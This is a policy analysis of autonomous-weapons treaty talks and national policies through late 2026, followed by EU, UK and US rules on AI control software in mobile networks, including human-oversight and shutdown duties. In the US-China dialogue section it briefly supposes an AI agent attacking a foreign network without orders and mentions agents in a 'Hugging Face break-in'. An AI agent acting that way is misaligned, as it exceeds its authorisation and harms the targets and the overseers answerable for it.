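Most supporters of a treaty favour two tiers, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since some of them may be wounded or surrendering. It would allow the remaining weapons to target only objects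 that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft kept a requirement for human judgement and control and listed practical measures for meeting it. The draft also prohibited the use of these weapons where commanders could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. But it did not ban targeting people, and it dropped the earlier versions'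 rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

The text changed again in the last week. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The chair said the agreed elements still require "control and human judgement" and specify how people exercise them. According to a UN transcript of the final day, Türkiye had already said that it interpreted these words as creating no new legal standard and not requiring a person to control the weapon directly at every stage.

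The same transcript shows that the definition is more precise than the rule on control. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended, so an army could not exempt a drone by calling its autonomy a backup mode. He also distinguished between a weapon used against a particular formation that personnel have identified and one that selects its own targets within a class. The second falls under the definition. The American directive uses the same distinction to separate autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. If later negotiators keep this wording, states with very different policies will at least share a definition of the weapons they disagree about.

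### The October vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The committee sends its texts to the full Assembly for a further vote. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the previous year's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but such resolutions do not bind states.

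The United States and Russia oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Russia told the preparatory meeting that these weapons could reduce wartime harm to civilians and other protected people, and that discussing them outside the CCW, where Russia has a veto, would be counterproductive.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that their proposal failed. Russia's objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates reached a compromise only after talking through the night, according to The News International's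 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

That compromise, reached on 21 November, gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

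The mandate is a modest step forward, because the group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, and in November nearly 100 states supported a binding treaty but did not overcome opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. Unless one of those governments changes its position, the most likely result in 2028 is a non-binding text or a treaty with few new restrictions.

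### The United Kingdom, China, Russia and NATO

National policies matter more in the meantime. The table compares four of them, using policy documents and papers submitted to the Geneva talks.

| | What it defines | What a person must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No official definition of an autonomous weapon | Be involved to a degree that suits the context when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets | Military lawyers and officials responsible for AI |
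| China | "Unacceptable" weapons, by five features | Remain able to halt an acceptable weapon | No outside body |
| Russia | Uncrewed systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions without an operator | Keep control, in a form that each state chooses | No outside body |
| NATO | Six principles for the responsible use of AI | Interact appropriately with the system and be able to switch it off | Member states, with advice from a NATO review board |

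The British wording comes from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. It allows a person to control a weapon either by supervising it in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the government adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Without a definition, outsiders will find it hard to tell which weapons the policy covers.

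Joint Service Publication 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. Software that recommends targets therefore needs a risk assessment even if nobody classifies it as a weapon. This is an advantage because Britain plans to connect its sensors and weapons through a "digital targeting web" by 2027. However, the officials who check compliance work for the same ministry that wants the software.

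Britain has been cautious about a treaty. It did not join 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. In September 2026, Britain asked for a mandate that would have broad support and preserve the consensus.

China's definition is much narrower. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself to do things people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features, a ban would cover almost nothing an army would want, because commanders need to be able to stop their own weapons and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. A drone swarm that chose its own targets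 could be acceptable if people could still stop it. China can therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons while continuing to develop highly autonomous ones.

Russia's definition of autonomous weapons, from a 2019 paper, excludes munitions. A drone that destroys itself on impact, such as the V2U, is arguably a munition, so the definition might exclude the type of autonomous weapon Russia is most often said to use. Russia also accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, no other government could show that Russia had too little control over a weapon.

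NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, are the most concrete of the four on faults. They call for people to be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. NATO can apply them immediately to the version of the Maven Smart System that it bought for its own command in 2025. The principles do not specify how much control a weapon needs, and each member keeps its own policy on autonomous weapons. A common policy would be hard to agree on because NATO also works by consensus, and Belgium wants treaty negotiations while the United States opposes a treaty.

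### Voluntary commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states promise legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials, training to reduce automation bias, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures address several weaknesses that experiments have found in human review, but the declaration has no inspectors and no penalty for a state that ignores it.

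Support for the statements issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has weakened. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. About 60 endorsed a blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed a set of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

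### Promises about nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it covers only that decision. It would not prevent either side from using AI to interpret warning signals or draft options for a leader.

A year later, the General Assembly adopted a broader text demanding human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

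Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use, so their votes are not good evidence that they want machines to make such decisions. They may have objected to being told how to run their whole command system, parts of which have long been automated. The vote does show that it is much harder for states to agree on human control of the systems around a nuclear decision than on human control of the decision itself.

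### The US-China dialogue on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also arranged a separate dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command (HeadTopics, 2026, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*).

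The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have published a text, so it is unclear whether the guardrails apply to weapons. The incident channel may be more useful, because a quick call might prevent retaliation if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders. But the government making the call would first have to know that the agent was its own, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

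### Whether a treaty would do better

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments under military pressure abandon voluntary rules. The number of endorsements at the REAIM summits fell as armies adopted more AI, which is some evidence for this. The comparison is imperfect because the three texts differed and the American government had changed.

States also leave binding treaties when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. But they had to give six months' notice and defend the decision in public. A government can drop a non-binding promise about AI without telling anyone, and its allies and its own officers may go on relying on that promise.

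The claim that existing law is enough is only partly convincing. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how long a drone may search or whether someone must be able to recall it. Two states could review the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions and both believe they had complied. Austria warned in September about such a "myriad of national approaches". A treaty that only required "context-appropriate" control would not resolve this disagreement. Specific rules, such as a ban on weapons that target people, would help more, but the expert group could not agree on rules of that kind.

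Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's autonomy depends on its software, which an army could change after the inspectors left. A treaty could require armies to keep records of each attack and produce them after a disputed strike, though the army under suspicion would still hold the records.

States have sometimes accepted bans without inspections. For example, a 1995 protocol to the CCW prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and such lasers have not become a common weapon. However, armies gave up little by renouncing them. A drone that can keep fighting when its link is jammed is far more valuable, so states would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban.

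Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then block the text, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, as they did from both treaties. The states that joined could still refuse to sell parts for prohibited weapons, or to let allies use such weapons from their territory. A member at war with a country that had not joined would get much less protection from the treaty, and its commanders would face autonomous weapons that they could not lawfully use themselves.

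## Rules for AI in telecommunications networks

Telecommunications operators have detailed legal duties on security, outages and emergency calls, and regulators can fine them for breaches. Most of these duties apply whether a person or a program runs the network. The European Union has added duties specific to AI, but they probably don't apply to most of the software that controls mobile networks, and they exclude military use.

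### When network software counts as high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets strict rules for "high-risk" AI, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure such as public mobile networks, cloud services and data centres. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the infrastructure category narrowly. The user must be an organisation that its government has designated as critical under a separate directive, and the software must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, thereby preventing injury or property damage.

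The Commission's only example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission excludes software that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages repair requests, as well as software used solely for cybersecurity. On this reading, an xApp that moves phones from a crowded radio site to a quieter one is not a safety component, even if a designated operator runs it.

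It is less certain whether programs that can cut people off from the network count as safety components under the EU AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component even if it has no safety purpose. An rApp that switches off radio sites to save power could qualify, because a mistake during a flood might block emergency calls.

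The draft guidelines, which the Commission published two months before the Omnibus became law, suggest the opposite. Under them, regulators should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. An operator could argue that phones can place emergency calls through another company's network, but this safeguard failed for many callers in the Rogers, Optus and AT&T outages.

The Commission is also stricter with other sectors. It treats AI that controls road traffic as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) also lists AI that looks for anomalies in critical functions of an electricity grid. A mobile network failure that prevents people from calling an ambulance can do comparable harm, so the different treatment is hard to justify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification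 on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator that relies on the draft therefore takes a real legal risk with a program that can switch off coverage, but very little with one that only forecasts network traffic.

### What high-risk status would require, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a fast control program could comply if it had suitable limits and a reliable way to stop it.

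Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These requirements are sensible but leave important details to the companies. Nobody has to measure how many of the AI's errors its supervisors catch. Article 14 also doesn't require the stop command to travel over a separate link, which Rogers lacked in 2022. For a mobile network, a safe state would usually mean returning to the last good settings, not shutting the network down.

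The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some radio equipment. This group excludes equipment that needs outside certification only because of its use of the radio spectrum or because of electromagnetic interference that does not affect safety.

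Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. A vendor that installs one copy in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged design for years. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change, and models need retraining because they gradually become less accurate as traffic patterns shift. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

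### One traffic-control model, two buyers

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, deals with systems with both military and civilian uses. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu and the consultancy DATUREX reproduce parts of the recital.

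Suppose a vendor sells the same traffic-control model to a mobile operator and to an army that runs its own field network.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor offers the model to both buyers | Yes | The vendor |
| The operator runs it on a public network | Yes | The operator |
| The army runs it for military communications | No | Nobody |
| The army lets relief agencies use its network and the model after a flood | Yes, for that use | The army, unless the model already complies |
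| The vendor makes a separate version only for the army | No | Nobody |

The vendor's and operator's duties under the Act depend on whether the model is high-risk. If it only optimises traffic, they have few duties. The main one is to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and the Omnibus states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. If the model is a safety component for a designated operator, the vendor must meet the design and testing requirements, including Article 14, and the operator must supervise the model. The army has none of these duties while its use is purely military, though its own rules still apply. It may benefit indirectly because the vendor had to test the model it is buying for civilian customers.

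The exclusion depends on what the AI is used for, so it also covers a private contractor that runs the field network solely for the army. But a public operator that carries some military traffic does not use its AI exclusively for defence, so on the wording of Article 2(3) it remains under the Act.

In the flood case, the army would become responsible for compliance when it had least time for paperwork, although only a high-risk model would require much. Shared networks raise another difficulty, because the Act covers public security but not national security (recital 24, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The two are difficult to separate in practice, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog. If soldiers and police use the same network after a terrorist attack, lawyers could reasonably disagree about which rules apply.

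### Duties that apply with or without AI

The general security rules matter more to most operators. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers providers of public communications networks, whatever the provider's size. They must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and prepare backups and recovery plans. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally submit a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures.

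NIS2 defines an incident broadly enough to include an unintended loss of service, so an xApp that disconnects a whole region could trigger the reporting duty even without an attacker. Separate EU telecommunications law requires voice providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable. A power-saving program that blocks emergency calls could put its operator in breach of that duty even if the AI Act does not treat the program as high-risk.

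In January 2026, the Commission proposed simplifying NIS2. It also proposed powers to make mobile operators remove equipment from suppliers it considers high-risk. Neither proposal changes an operator's duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers of public networks to identify, reduce and prepare for "security compromises". The term includes anything that compromises a network's availability or performance, even by accident. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover. A code of practice from 2022 gives detailed technical guidance, and the government consulted on updating it in 2025. A provider may depart from the code, but Ofcom can require it to explain why.

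British regulations under the act also address the loss of a supplier. An operator must have a written plan for keeping its network running if a supplier's goods or services are interrupted. It must also take appropriate measures so that it could, if necessary, run the network without people, equipment or stored data outside the country. For an operator whose AI runs on a foreign cloud, this means having another way to control the network. The US government's bar on suppliers disabling its AI models is meant to prevent deliberate withdrawal, while the British approach also helps if a supplier goes bankrupt or its data centre burns down.

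American carriers have narrower duties. They must report large outages to the FCC, and companies that deliver 911 calls to emergency centres must certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures to keep the service reliable. Other rules restrict equipment from certain Chinese companies. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that a 1994 wiretapping law obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. A new FCC majority withdrew the ruling in November 2025, arguing that the ruling had misread the law and that cooperation with carriers worked better. The ruling had been the closest thing to a general federal duty on carriers to secure their networks. The reporting rules help regulators learn from outages but do not require carriers to limit what their AI can change.

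### Guidance on fallback, limits and suppliers

Guidance on AI safeguards is more specific than most of these laws, but it is not binding on operators. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies recommend that staff keep the skills to run a plant manually and that the AI be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. They also recommend that people remain responsible for important decisions, and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They advise buyers to ask vendors where a product contains AI, seek the ability to switch those features off, and avoid giving outsiders a permanent connection into the control system.

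Most mobile network software is not operational technology in this sense, so these principles apply to it mainly by analogy. The analogy works well for an AI agent that repairs radio sites, but less well for an xApp that acts within a second, because nobody could take over the xApp's work by hand. The realistic fallback for such an xApp is a simpler program with fixed rules.

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the Open RAN specifications, concentrates on controlling access. According to Katsis and colleagues, its baseline protections and those of the mobile standards body 3GPP are secure connections, mutual authentication and integrity checks. These protect individual components, but Katsis and colleagues find no overall system for reassessing what each component should be trusted to do as threats change. They suggest that buyers verify outside vendors' models using benchmark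 datasets and the vendors' training records. The RIC's design also includes a function that resolves conflicts between xApps. This function limits automatic changes when two xApps disagree, but not when a single xApp makes a bad decision.

Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, point out that the open design also has security advantages. An operator can isolate or update one faulty part without replacing the whole system, and can install its own program to detect attacks instead of waiting for a single vendor. But the open interfaces also give attackers more places to attack. This trade-off will matter more as the technology spreads. Liang and Zhang cite an industry forecast of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade.

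ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. Under these requirements, operators should be able to restore a known good state after an attack, and an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers should treat a major model update as a new version and test it again. This would help when a supplier quietly changes its model, but only if the supplier admits that the update is major. The requirements are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Operators can make them compulsory for suppliers by writing them into purchasing contracts, which may be the quickest way to give any of this guidance legal force.

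### Who answers for the military's dependence

Network rules mainly cover the security and availability of a service, while weapons rules cover the decision to use force, so a failure involving both can be covered by neither. Suppose an operator's AI moves capacity from a quiet valley to a crowded stadium while an army is using the public network to fly drones in the valley. The drones lose their link and continue autonomously, as their approved design allows. The operator may have met every public service standard and the army may have followed its weapons policy, but no regulator would normally have examined the designs of the network AI and the drones together.

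No single body appears to oversee the armed forces' dependence on public telecommunications networks. Telecommunications regulators supervise operators but usually have no authority over military planning. Defence ministries can review their own communications, but they don't control how an operator automates a public network. In 2016, NATO members agreed on baseline requirements for national resilience, which include civil communications that keep working in a crisis. Each government decides how to meet these requirements, and NATO cannot fine an operator.

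Armed forces can obtain some protection for themselves. In the United States, a federal programme requires carriers to prioritise restoring enrolled circuits that matter to national security or emergency response. This shortens an outage but does not prevent one. A contract can also specify availability, advance notice of major changes and a separate route for critical traffic. But the FirstNet outage showed that contract terms do not replace a second network.

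The armed force is best placed to arrange that second network, because it knows which missions would fail without the first. The operator often doesn't know, since armed forces have good reasons to hide which connections carry their drone video. The AI vendor may know even less, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, an operator that the government has designated as critical does not have to tell its vendor about the designation.
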